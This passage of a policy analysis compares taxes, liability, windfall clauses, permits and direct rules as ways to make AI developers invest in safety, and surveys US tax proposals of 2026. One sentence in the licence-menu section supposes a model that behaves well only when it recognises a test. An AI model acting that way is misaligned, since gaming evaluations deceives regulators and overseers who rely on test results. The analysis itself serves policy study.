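
*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, considers a different version, in which companies could deduct an extra 50 percent of their safety costs from taxable profit. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the extra deduction would save a company 10.5 cents per dollar spent on safety, but a company without profits would save nothing right away. The post concludes that the idea has more problems than benefits.

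#### Rewards or penalties?

Arbel thinks rewards would not only be politically appealing but also strengthen the people inside each company who already care about AI safety. That matters because much of AI safety depends on what employees do when no regulator is watching. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, for example, the US nuclear industry set up its own body to spread safety norms before regulators had written them into rules. The example only weakly supports rewards, since it took a frightening accident to prompt the industry to act.

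Arbel would also use prestige to encourage safety. Participants in a US programme that officially recognises safe workplaces have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. But safe workplaces are more likely to apply and be accepted, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the recognition itself improves safety.

Arbel's view that rewards have little downside holds only if companies cannot relabel capability work as safety work. In the two-developer race, each unit of speed costs 1. If developers could claim a 25 percent credit on all of that cost, it would fall to 0.75 and total speed would rise from 50 to 66.7. If they could relabel only a fifth of it, total speed would rise to 52.6. With a speed tax of 4 already in place, relabelling all of it would raise total speed only from 10 to 10.5. Credits are therefore much less risky when added to a tax than when used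 instead of one.

ARI's publication requirement offers some protection because outside researchers could see what the money had paid for. It would not settle the many cases in which the same work makes a model both safer and more capable.

### A levy on cooperation between developers

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes raising money for alignment research from deals between developers. An independent "matchmaker" would help them share computing power, data and technical discoveries, and would charge a fee for each deal. Cooperation makes the developers more valuable, but it also brings forward the day when they release a dangerous system, which leaves less time for safety research. The fee is meant to equal the extra expected damage:

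fee = λe^(−λτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ × D

In this formula, λ is how fast safety research progresses and τ is the number of years of research before release. The chance that the system is unsafe is e^(−λτ). A deal multiplies the developers' value by k, and that value otherwise grows at a yearly rate of μ. A disaster does damage D.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and τ is five years, so the system has an 8 percent chance of being unsafe. A deal adds 10 percent to the value of two developers that are growing by 50 percent a year. Each is then ready to release about 0.2 years sooner, which raises the chance of disaster by roughly 0.8 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $2 trillion, the expected damage rises by about $16 billion. Kapelko's formula gives $33 billion because it adds the two developers' time savings together. That would be right only if each release could separately do the full $2 trillion of damage.

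Participation is voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with a fee this large. Two developers worth $1 trillion each would gain $200 billion from the deal, so they could afford the fee. But they would pay it only if arranging the deal themselves cost more, and the lawyers and engineers would cost less than $16 billion. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are very expensive to arrange, and argues that developers would not bypass the matchmaker because they would fear losing access to future deals. But if developers can cooperate without the matchmaker, they lose little by being excluded. A fee that covered the real damage would probably have to be compulsory.

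#### When the levy speeds up the race

Kapelko's most useful result concerns what happens when some of the research money advances capability by accident. Let ρ be the fraction that leaks in this way. The fund succeeds if safety research reaches the necessary level before the leading developer is ready to release. In the simpler version of the model, this is possible only if

ρ < A/(A + B)

A is larger when alignment spending is more effective and when the leading developer has further to go. B is larger when leaked money speeds up capability more and when more safety progress is needed.

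If A and B are equal, the limit on the leak is 50 percent. A leak of 25 percent doubles the money the fund needs, and a leak of 40 percent multiplies it by five. At 50 percent or more, no amount is enough, because each extra dollar brings the dangerous release closer at least as fast as it brings safety closer. In a stricter version, where safety builds up gradually, even a small leak makes a very large fund counterproductive.

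To keep ρ low, Kapelko would fund only projects that pass a test based on the work of Ren and colleagues, who measured how closely safety scores follow general capability. But a correlation between test scores does not measure a share of money, so a safety test with a 79 percent correlation does not show that 79 percent of the research behind it went into capability.

The condition is also too optimistic because it leaves out how the deals themselves boost capability. In Kapelko's comparison of the fund's progress with the leading developer's, more deals bring in more money but bring the release closer only through leaks. Once the boost is included, more deals can make the race more dangerous even if every dollar goes to pure alignment research. They help only if the fee from a deal buys enough safety to make up for the time lost by bringing the release closer.

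### Taxing the prize

A *windfall clause* is a developer's promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits it makes from AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the idea in 2020, mainly to share the benefits of AI more widely. The clause also gives developers less reason to race because, like a tax, it reduces the profit they would keep if they won.

If developers must give up 80 percent of the prize of 100, they compete for only 20. Each extra unit of speed then adds 10/X to a developer's expected winnings and still costs 1, so the total speed is 10, the same as with a speed tax of 4. Nobody has to measure speed, which is a considerable advantage. But the developers pay more for the same result. Each expects to earn 5 instead of 25, so they would drop out if entering the race had a fixed cost of more than 5.

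Sharing the 80 equally between the two developers would avoid this. The winner would end up with 60 and the loser with 40, so winning would still be worth an extra 20 and the total speed would still be 10. Each developer would expect to earn 45. The refund does not weaken the incentive in this case because the revenue is 80 whoever wins.

The government needs to know as much about the prize to set a windfall clause as it does to set a speed tax. If the prize were really 200, an 80 percent clause and a speed tax of 4 would both leave the total speed at 20. The clause also takes the same share from a careful winner as from a reckless one, so it can slow the race but cannot replace a charge on harm.

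#### Would developers sign?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which teams give up safety for a better chance of winning. In their version, developers still get some satisfaction from the money they give away, and how much depends on which causes receive it. The clause narrows the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, so the winner takes more precautions.

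Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, and value a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents. By the model's formulas, the chance of disaster is 23 percent without a clause, 7 percent if they pledge 80 percent of the prize, and zero if they pledge all of it. Either pledge leaves the developers slightly better off, because they value the extra safety more than the lost profit. They would pledge everything as long as they valued a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more.

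Developers are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from making it safer. A clear leader can also benefit from signing. If its lead would otherwise allow it only half of full safety, it does best by pledging 62.5 percent of the prize, which is just enough to make full precautions worthwhile. A leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway would only lose by signing.

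Bova and colleagues would have the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no developer gives up its profits alone. This would also let a single holdout block the agreement, a problem that a compulsory tax would not have. But either one could fail when payment is due, because a company that had just won the race to build transformative AI might be powerful enough to refuse. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this danger for the clause. It is a reason to collect some of the money earlier, while developers are still competing.

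### Could a regulator come to depend on violations?

A regulator funded by fines would lose its income if everyone obeyed the law. In the earlier example of a skipped safety test, a fine above $10 billion would deter the developer, and the regulator would collect nothing. A fine of $9.9 billion would not deter the developer and, with a 20 percent chance of detection, would bring in almost $2 billion on average. A regulator that kept the fines and cared only about its budget would choose the smaller fine.

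A regulator that keeps the fines it collects would have a strong reason to investigate, whereas one with a fixed budget might let violations pass because catching them is hard work. Keeping the fines can therefore improve detection, but it can also distort the regulator's decisions about how much to fine. A legislature could get most of the benefit by setting the fines itself and leaving the regulator to find violations, although the regulator would still gain more from punishing a violation than from preventing it.

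Revenue gives whoever sets a tax on speed a reason to charge too much. In the two-developer example, revenue keeps rising with the rate, from 40 at a tax of 4 to 45 at a tax of 9. But the higher tax cuts total speed to 5, and the net gain to society falls from 26.1 to 22.2.

The Swedish agency avoids both temptations. In 2024 it kept about 11 million of the 573 million kronor it charged, enough to cover its administrative costs, and its share does not grow when plants pollute more. It has openly reported that progress has stalled, and in 2023 it proposed extending the charge to boilers at pulp mills that are now exempt. The Swedish case shows that a government can run a large charge for decades without creating a regulator that depends on fines for its funding, but it doesn't show how such a regulator would behave.

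The danger is greater for programmes that depend on misconduct for their funding. The public safety projects that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would fund through recapture would receive money only after something had gone wrong. If the recaptured money went to the treasury and the projects had a fixed public budget, the research could begin before the failures it is supposed to prevent.

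## Taxes compared with direct regulation

A regulator can order developers to take precautions, or it can charge them for the risk that remains. A regulator that knew everything could work out the best precautions and then either require them or set a tax that made them worthwhile, so the choice would hardly matter. In practice, regulators and developers know different things, and the better approach is usually the one that relies on whoever knows more.

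### The case for taxes

Suppose two developers can each reduce risk, and each unit of risk removed prevents $12 million of expected harm. Removing x units costs Developer A x²/2 and Developer B 3x²/2, in millions of dollars. Each additional unit costs more than the last, and B pays three times as much as A for the same reduction.

| Policy | Units A removes | Units B removes | Harm prevented | Cost | Net gain |
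|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rule for both | 6 | 6 | $144 million | $72 million | $72 million |
| Tax of $12 million per unit of remaining risk | 12 | 4 | $192 million | $96 million | $96 million |

Under the tax, each developer keeps removing risk until removing the next unit would cost more than $12 million. A therefore removes more than B, because its costs are lower. To set the tax, the regulator needs to know only the harm from the risk. It could get the same result by ordering A to remove 12 units and B to remove four, but it would then need to know both cost formulas, and each developer would gain by exaggerating its costs.

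*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) extends this argument to cases where nobody knows the true harm. Kaplow and Shavell prove that a tax equal to the expected harm leads a firm to take the same precautions that a benevolent dictator who knew the firm's costs would order. The tax also keeps working when costs change. If someone invents a cheaper way to secure a model, developers taxed on risk will adopt it, whereas a fixed rule gives them no reason to go further until the regulator tightens it.

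| Instrument | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|
| A separate rule for each developer | The expected harm, and each developer's costs |
| One rule for all developers | The expected harm, and the range of costs across the industry |
| Ex-ante tax | The expected harm at each level of safety, and each developer's level |
| Ex-post tax | The damage after it happens, and who caused it |

The proof assumes that the regulator can observe how much of the harmful thing a firm produces. That assumption is reasonable for sulphur dioxide, but for AI, observing this is the hardest part of an ex-ante tax.

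### Weitzman's test

Economists often favour taxes over rules on principle. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), argued that they had no general reason to, and derived a formula for when each is better:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

Δ is the average gain to society from using a flat tax instead of a fixed rule, so a positive value favours the tax. C″ is how fast the cost of one more unit of safety rises as a firm does more. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and is normally negative because each unit is worth less than the last. σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of what one more unit costs, which measures its uncertainty about costs. Δ has the same sign as B″ + C″.

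For example, suppose the regulator estimates that a developer should do 10 units of safety work, and that the tenth unit both costs and is worth $10 million. Each unit may turn out to cost $2 million more or $2 million less than expected, with equal probability, so σ² is 4. Let C″ be 1. A rule requires 10 units in either case. A flat tax of $10 million for each missing unit leads the developer to do 8 units if costs are high and 12 if they are low.

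| | B″ = −3 | B″ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount of safety work (high costs, low costs) | 9.5, 10.5 | 8.7, 11.3 |
| Average loss from the rule | $0.5 million | $1.33 million |
| Average loss from the tax | $4.5 million | $0.33 million |
| Δ | −4 (the rule is better) | +1 (the tax is better) |

When B″ is −3, the value of each extra unit of safety work drops quickly around the target of 10. Falling two units short does serious damage, while two extra units add little, so the developer should stay close to the target. When B″ is −0.5, each unit is worth about the same, so the developer should do much more when safety is cheap.

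#### Which case does AI resemble?

Some AI risks look like the first case. Weitzman's examples of a sharp change in benefits include the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. Security against model theft may work the same way, since protection that almost stops a determined thief is worth far less than protection that succeeds. Rules also have an advantage when marginal costs are nearly flat. If every week of delay costs a developer about the same, a tax slightly below that cost will produce no delay, and one slightly above it may produce far too much.

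Everyday harms are closer to the second case. When a chatbot gives customers bad advice, each mistake avoided saves roughly the same amount, however many mistakes remain.

It is harder to tell whether catastrophic risk favours a tax or strict rules. People who favour strict rules tend to imagine a threshold amount of safety work that separates disaster from safety. If nobody knows where that threshold is, the expected benefit of safety work can rise much more smoothly than if it were known. Suppose the necessary amount is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 100. Then each unit up to 100 has the same 1 percent chance of being the one that prevents disaster, so each is worth the same, which favours a tax.

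Rules look better if the costs and benefits of safety rise together. The basic formula assumes that surprises about one are unrelated to surprises about the other. With AI they may well be linked, because a model that is unexpectedly hard to control is probably also more dangerous. A developer that pays a flat tax would then cut back on safety when it matters most. In the second case above, Δ would fall from +1 to −1 if each unit of safety were worth $1 million more whenever it cost $2 million more, and $1 million less whenever it cost $2 million less.

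Weitzman shows that taxes do better when many firms have unrelated costs, because a tax shifts work to the firms that can do it most cheaply. In the first case, Δ would rise from −4 to zero with three such firms and become positive with four. But the leading AI developers use similar methods, so a safety technique that works poorly for one will probably work poorly for the others. If their costs moved together perfectly, Δ would stay at −4 regardless of the number of developers.

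#### Does the tax have to be flat?

Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman compares rules only with a flat tax. A government could instead charge a rate that varies with the amount of harm, as income tax rates vary with income. In the first case, it could set the rate per missing unit of safety work at $10 million if the developer does ten units, $13 million if it does nine and $7 million if it does 11. The developer would then do 9.5 units if costs were high and 10.5 if they were low, which is exactly the right amount in each case. They also point out that a fixed rule is itself an extreme tax, with a rate of zero for anyone who complies and a prohibitive rate for anyone who doesn't.

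Weitzman had already accepted that a full schedule of charges could do better, but thought it would be too complicated to write and keep up to date. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is stronger for a pollutant that a meter can measure, but Weitzman's doubts carry more weight for AI, since a schedule requires the regulator to tell 9.5 units of safety from 10.5. Weitzman also observed that officials can sometimes easily check whether a firm has met a standard even when they cannot measure the harm. For example, a mine may leak an unknown amount of pollution into the ground, but an inspector can see whether it has installed the required equipment. Similarly, a regulator can check whether a developer ran a required test more easily than it can measure the remaining risk.

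### When developers are too optimistic

In Weitzman's model, developers know their own costs, which is useful information the regulator lacks. Guerreiro and colleagues consider developers whose private information is an overly optimistic belief about the danger. Their model has two periods, so a developer can test a product on a limited group before deciding whether to sell it to everyone.

In a simple example, 100 people would each pay 10 to use a product. Each user causes a small harm to each of the 100 people, for example by making fraud easier. Society estimates this harm at 0.2 per person, or 20 per user, so each user does more harm than the product is worth to them. The developer estimates it at 0.05 per person, or 5 per user, and so thinks the product is well worth releasing. The developer suffers none of the harm itself and can pay whatever it owes.

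An ex-post tax would work if the developer shared society's estimate, but this developer expects to pay only 5 per user, so it releases the product to everyone at once. By society's estimate, the release causes 2,000 of harm and 1,000 of benefit.

An ex-ante tax of 20 per user prevents that release, because the amount depends on the regulator's estimate and not the developer's. The regulator can set it without knowing what the developer believes. (If the developer suffered as much from the harm as any household, the right tax would be 20.15, and the regulator would need to know the developer's belief to calculate the extra 0.15.)

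The ex-ante tax works poorly for setting how many people to test the product on. Suppose the product is either harmless or causes harm of 0.4 per person, and a test on m people reveals which with probability √(m/100), so testing 16 people gives a 40 percent chance of an answer. Society thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, while the developer gives seven-to-one odds that the product is harmless. The second period is longer and counts 1.6 times as much as the first.

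Each test user costs society 10, the expected harm of 20 minus the benefit of 10. Finding out that the product is harmless would be worth 1,600, and society gives that even odds, so a test on m people is worth

800 × √(m/100) − 10m

This is highest at 16 people. A developer that pays a tax of 20 per user also loses 10 on each user, but it expects to gain much more from the test because it is nearly sure the result will be good. For this developer the 800 becomes 1,400, so it tests on 49 people.

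To correct this, the regulator would have to add a further charge based on the gap between the two beliefs, which comes to 240 for a test on 16 people. But a developer expecting this charge would claim to be as worried as the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend direct regulation, in which the regulator limits the test to 16 people and approves a full release only if the test shows the product is harmless. The developer has no reason to test on fewer people, since it earns money from each user, and the regulator never needs to ask what the developer believes. In the model, this achieves the social optimum.

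Developers have begun to run limited trials of AI models voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. Financial regulators have used limited trials since 2015, and the EU's AI Act also provides for them.

### How much better is the rule?

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, so when the developer disagrees with the regulator, the developer is wrong by assumption. The table also shows each policy's value if the developer were right. Its figures rest on the assumption that both the regulator and the developer accept the results of a successful test.

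| Policy | First-period users | Value if society's estimate is right | Value if the developer's estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 | −2,600 | 1,300 |
| Ex-post tax | 100 | −200 | 1,900 |
| Ex-ante tax of 20 per user | 49 | 70 | 1,225 |
| Test on 16 people, then approval | 16 | 160 | 640 |

The rule is best if society is right, but if the developer is right, it loses two-thirds of the value that the ex-post tax would achieve. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, but it still has to estimate the harm, how informative a test will be and what the product is worth to users. If the regulator is confidently wrong, a rule will do damage just as an ex-ante tax would.

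The rule's advantage over taxes can also be small. Suppose half of all developers hold the optimistic belief, half agree with society, and the regulator can't tell them apart. The best flat tax for the first period is about 25 per user. Under that tax, optimistic developers test on 22 people and the others on seven, and the average value is 149, compared with 160 under the rule. In the second period, the best flat tax does as well as the rule because the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a product that turns out to be harmful.

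If nobody can reverse a release, the model has no second period and testing has no value, so an ex-ante tax of 20 and a ban have the same effect. An ex-post tax still fails because the optimistic developer expects to pay little.

A tax can copy the rule exactly. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a discontinuous tax that is zero if the developer tests on the ideal number of people and otherwise takes its revenue and anything else it might hope to gain from the test. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's point that a rule is an extreme kind of tax. A tax equal to the harm fails in the model, as does a flat-rate tax. The regulator needs the same information for the discontinuous tax as for the rule, so the choice between them depends mostly on law and administration.

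The rule does have a practical advantage over a tax if the developer has limited money. If the developer could pay no more in tax than the product earned, test users would cost it nothing, and it would test on all 100 people. The rule would still limit the test to 16.

The model also has only one developer. Adding competitors would probably strengthen the case for rules, because in Qi's example of two firms rushing to release, a minimum standard worked much better than a tax equal to the harm.

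Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability and other ex-post charges work well when developers know much more than the regulator and broadly agree with it about the danger. They favour testing and approval when developers and the regulator disagree about the danger, or when developers can't pay. Developers know their own models best, but they also profit from believing those models are safe, so the same company could both know much more than the regulator and disagree with it about the danger.

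### Weak rules that backfire

When a specialist company adapts a developer's general-purpose model for hospitals or law firms, a rule for one company can change what the other does. According to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a minimum safety standard for the specialist can make the final product less safe.

In the main example, the developer works on the model's performance and safety first, and the specialist then adds to both. Each unit of performance or safety in the final product earns 1 unit of revenue, which the two companies share equally. Each company's cost is the square of the performance it adds plus the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. The table applies the model's formulas to different standards.

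| Minimum standard | Safety the developer adds | Safety the specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 1 for the specialist's product | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model and 1 for the specialist's product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

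A standard of 0.4 lowers safety by a fifth, even though the product already exceeds it. The developer knows that the specialist will now reach 0.4 without any help, so it stops working on safety, and the specialist does just enough to comply. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will backfire in a broad class of cases in which both companies would have worked on safety anyway.

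A strict standard for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the specialist pays for most of the work and makes no profit. When strict standards apply to both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each company wanted the other to do more safety work but could not trust its promise to do so, and the standards make those promises binding.

Laufer and colleagues do not consider taxes, but their formulas suggest that a tax would avoid this problem. Under the weak standard, the specialist makes up for whatever safety the developer leaves out. If the specialist instead paid a tax of 0.2 for each unit of safety that its product lacked, it would add 0.35 whatever the developer did. The developer would then have no reason to cut its own 0.25, and total safety would rise to 0.6.

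The example assumes that one company's safety work can replace the other's, but some of that work may be possible only for the developer. A specialist can test a medical chatbot's advice but may be unable to remove a dangerous skill that the developer left in the underlying model.

### What rivals tell the regulator

A regulator that approves products will often need to ask the industry about them. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that competition can leave a regulator knowing less, even though there are more companies to ask.

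In one model, an established company dominates a market, and a regulator must decide whether to approve a new technology that could replace its product. Only the companies know how good the technology is. Newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves it, so they recommend approval even when the technology is harmful, and the regulator learns little from them. The established company has something to lose, which makes its support more credible, but it will support the technology only if it expects to win the new market.

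If each company is equally likely to have the best version of the technology, the established company will win at most half the time against one rival and at most a tenth of the time against nine. The more rivals it has, the more often it opposes a technology that would have been good for everyone else. If the regulator mainly wants to avoid harm, the chance of approval therefore falls towards zero as the number of companies grows.

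Callander and Li compare this with the history of FM radio. In the 1930s the dominant radio company, RCA, warned US regulators that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The regulators couldn't test these claims and restricted FM, which delayed its spread for more than a decade.

The model applies to technologies that are hard to withdraw, such as advanced AI, but it assumes that companies can only make claims, not submit proof, and that the regulator can't charge them anything. Both limits matter for the choice of instrument. Compulsory tests produce evidence that doesn't depend on a company's word, although they can miss effects on society as a whole. OxyContin passed its clinical trials and still caused an epidemic of addiction. A tax or liability would also make a newcomer's claim more credible, because the newcomer would pay if it were wrong.

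### Combining taxes and rules

A government can also combine a minimum standard with a tax. Kaplow and Shavell credit Roberts and Spence with showing in 1976 that a mix of flat taxes and limits on quantity works better than either alone. In the first of the two cases used for Weitzman's formula, a fixed rule lost an average of $0.5 million and a flat tax $4.5 million. Suppose the government instead requires at least 9.5 units of safety work and charges $8.5 million for each unit below some higher target. The developer does the minimum of 9.5 units if costs are high, and the tax leads it to do 10.5 if they are low. Both amounts are exactly right, although the match would be less exact with more than two possible costs.

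For AI, direct regulation and taxes could address different problems. A minimum standard could cover harms that a developer could never pay for, and a tax on the remaining risk would give the developer a reason to exceed that standard. The standard would also limit the damage if the regulator set the tax too low.

#### Tradable permits

With tradable permits, the regulator limits the total amount of risk, and companies buy and sell the right to cause it. In the example of Developers A and B, it could limit the number of permits so that the two had to remove 16 units of risk between them. B would buy permits from A until A was removing 12 units and B four, the same as under the tax. The regulator would not need to know which company had lower costs, but it would have to know that 16 was the right total.

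Trading permits makes sense only if one company's precautions can make up for another's neglect. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis and finds that fixed limits may be better than tradable permits when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the goods' benefits are independent, or each good makes the other more valuable, permits are never the best instrument. Each company's security against theft makes the other's more valuable, because a criminal who wants a dangerous model has to steal only one. Extra security at one company is therefore of little use if that company has sold another the right to neglect security.

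#### Getting developers to reveal what they know

Permits can also encourage companies to be honest about their costs. In 1977, the economist Evan Kwerel proposed that a regulator ask companies for their costs, use the answers to decide how many permits to issue, and promise to buy back unused permits at a price equal to the marginal harm.

Suppose that when developers cause E units of risk in total, one more unit does harm of E and is worth 20 − E to them. If they report this truthfully, the regulator issues 10 permits and the price is 10. If they exaggerate and report 24 − E, the regulator issues 12 permits, but its promise to buy them back at 12 keeps the price at 12. If they understate and report 16 − E, the regulator issues only eight, and scarcity drives the price up to 12. Either lie costs them more than telling the truth. The scheme assumes that the regulator knows the harm and that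 no company is large enough to move the price, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

The economist Roland Fryer suggested a simpler approach in March 2026, according to the blog summary *WSJ Opinion*. A developer could either open itself to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability. Suppose an audit would cost a safe developer $5 million, while liability would cost it $20 million on average. It would choose the audit. Suppose a dangerous developer expects liability to cost it $200 million, while an audit would expose it and cost it $500 million. It would choose liability. The regulator learns from these choices which developers are dangerous. The summary notes that some start-ups don't know how risky their own systems are and might choose wrongly. The plan also relies on dangerous developers being able to pay for the harm they cause.

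*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out which requirements a regulator can enforce through such choices. In its scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn, depending on how its model does in tests. Suppose the fee is 15 and the licence allows the developer to earn 20 if its model passes a randomly chosen test, and nothing otherwise. A developer whose model passes 90 percent of such tests can expect to earn 18 on average, so it enters. A developer whose model passes 60 percent can expect only 12, so it stays out. The regulator doesn't have to know either percentage, because only developers whose models pass more than 75 percent of the time can expect to profit.

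They prove that a menu can keep out every model that breaks a requirement, while admitting every model that meets it, only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary.) A single pass rate satisfies this condition, but a checklist usually doesn't. Suppose a model must pass more than 75 percent of both security tests and honesty tests. One model scores 95 percent on security and 65 percent on honesty, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that answers each request with one of the two, chosen at random with equal odds, will score 80 percent on both. A menu redesigned to exclude this developer will also exclude one whose single model scores 80 percent on both.

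Singh and colleagues tried the scheme on image classifiers that identify birds. One classifier relied too much on the background, such as water behind a seabird, and its licence never earned back the fee of 15. Another, which relied less on the background, earned the maximum of 250. This shows that the incentives can work when the tests measure what the regulator cares about. But a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would still earn its licence, as would one whose worst failure was too rare to appear in the sample.

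## Enacting such a tax at home and across borders

The main AI taxes that US lawmakers had proposed or passed by late 2026 are meant to raise revenue, share the wealth from AI, or make data centres pay for their effects on electricity bills and local communities. None of these taxes depends on how safe a developer's systems are. Bills on AI safety use direct regulation instead.

### What lawmakers have proposed

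The largest proposal is a bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in June 2026, which would require any AI company with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year to give half its stock to a public fund. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, and it would pay out 5 percent of its average value each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a year for each of 340 million Americans, not $1,000 a month as the headline states.

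Taking half the stock would not change how fast a developer wants to spend the money it already has. In the two-developer race, the government would receive half the winnings but also bear half the costs, so the most profitable speed would stay the same. But it would slow both careful and careless companies by making new money more expensive to raise, because the government would get a free share for every new share an investor bought.

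The government's votes might do more for safety. The government would own half of both competitors and gain nothing when one beat the other, so it could press both to slow down. A seven-member commission would control those votes. The bill reserves seats for experts in labour, the AI industry, national security, privacy and fund management, but none for an expert in AI safety.

Faivre and Cen describe two other plans in the Senate. Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from technology companies and spend them on workers, infrastructure and environmental damage. Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with attention to data centres' energy use.

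States have acted on electricity and local costs. Virginia's legislators approved what appears to be the first US tax directly on data centres' electricity use. Ohio's utility regulator instead requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

Congress may follow. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) summarises proposals from senators of both parties, including one from Ron Wyden, who will chair the committee responsible for taxes. Several of these proposals would also end "bonus depreciation", which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years.

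| Proposal | Charge | Main purpose | How a company could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Half the company's stock | Sharing AI wealth | Keep gross receipts below $200 million |
| Virginia | Tax on data centres' electricity | Revenue and local costs | Use less electricity |
| Wyden (draft) | Share of data centres' gross revenue, at a rate not yet set | Revenue and local costs | Sell less computing |
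| Gallego | 10% of data centres' gross revenue | Revenue and local costs | Sell less computing |
| Moreno | Amount equal to any state or local incentives | Cancelling subsidies | Accept smaller incentives |
| Warner | Loss of bonus depreciation | Energy efficiency | Meet a green building standard |

Nothing in the last column makes a model safer. Most of these charges would raise the price of computing power, which Jensen and co-authors found could increase or reduce safety.

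Mark Warner's proposal comes closest to the design of a safety tax, because a company keeps a tax benefit if it meets an outside standard. According to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), denying bonus depreciation to AI data centres would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. If Congress exempted developers that passed a safety audit, up to about $3 billion a year would depend on the audit results. However, much of that money would come from companies that own data centres and do not develop models.

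*34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper (Ramzanali, 2026), lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation and five general tax reforms. Their aims include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and limiting corporate power. None is a tax on unsafe AI, although a legislature could tie the rates of some, such as the AI revenue tax, to a safety score.

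Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit, and that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. If AI replaced many workers, the government would collect less tax just when more people needed help, which explains the emphasis on revenue.

Lawmakers prefer rules to taxes for AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt a risk framework. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would require safety tests and independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The draft would also override state regulation of AI development for three years. Such audits could eventually supply the risk scores that a safety tax needs.

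### Passing and running a safety tax

A tax has a better chance in the US Senate than most other bills. Senators normally need 60 votes to end debate, but they can pass tax and spending measures by simple majority through budget reconciliation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in January 2027. A tax could therefore pass without Republican votes even if five Democrats opposed it.

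Democrats could not pass the tax over the president's veto. An override takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, and Democrats will have 56 senators and about 259 representatives.

Reconciliation also suits some taxes better than others. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its purpose. A tax on electricity would easily pass this test. A tax on risk might pass too, but the compulsory audits it needs look more like regulation, and the Senate might have to drop them.

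A government that enacts a tax already has people to collect it. Faivre and Cen note that tax authorities hold records on many AI companies and can check new filings against them. Companies already employ accountants, so a small firm might not have to hire a new compliance team as it would under a specialised AI law.

The revenue could also pay for expertise the government lacks. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that works on AI testing. Warner's proposal would raise about 300 times as much each year. A narrower fee would be enough to pay for this expertise. The United States already funds part of its tobacco regulation this way, with fees on tobacco companies.

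#### Who would judge the risk?

A tax inspector can check a company's revenue or electricity use, but cannot tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The existing tax system is therefore best at collecting taxes on things like revenue and electricity, which do the least for safety. Congress could have a specialist agency score each developer's risk and the tax authority collect the tax. The orphan drug credit works this way, since the drug regulator decides which medicines qualify. But the agency would take years to build, so a safety tax would lose much of the speed that makes taxation attractive.

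#### Exemptions and thresholds

AI companies have the money and technical knowledge to influence how lawmakers write a tax, while the people it would protect are scattered and mostly unorganised. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates. By Ramzanali's count, five large technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and Amazon's effective rate was 1.4 percent against an official rate of 21 percent. These breaks show how much the details of a tax can change what companies pay, though they have nothing to do with safety.

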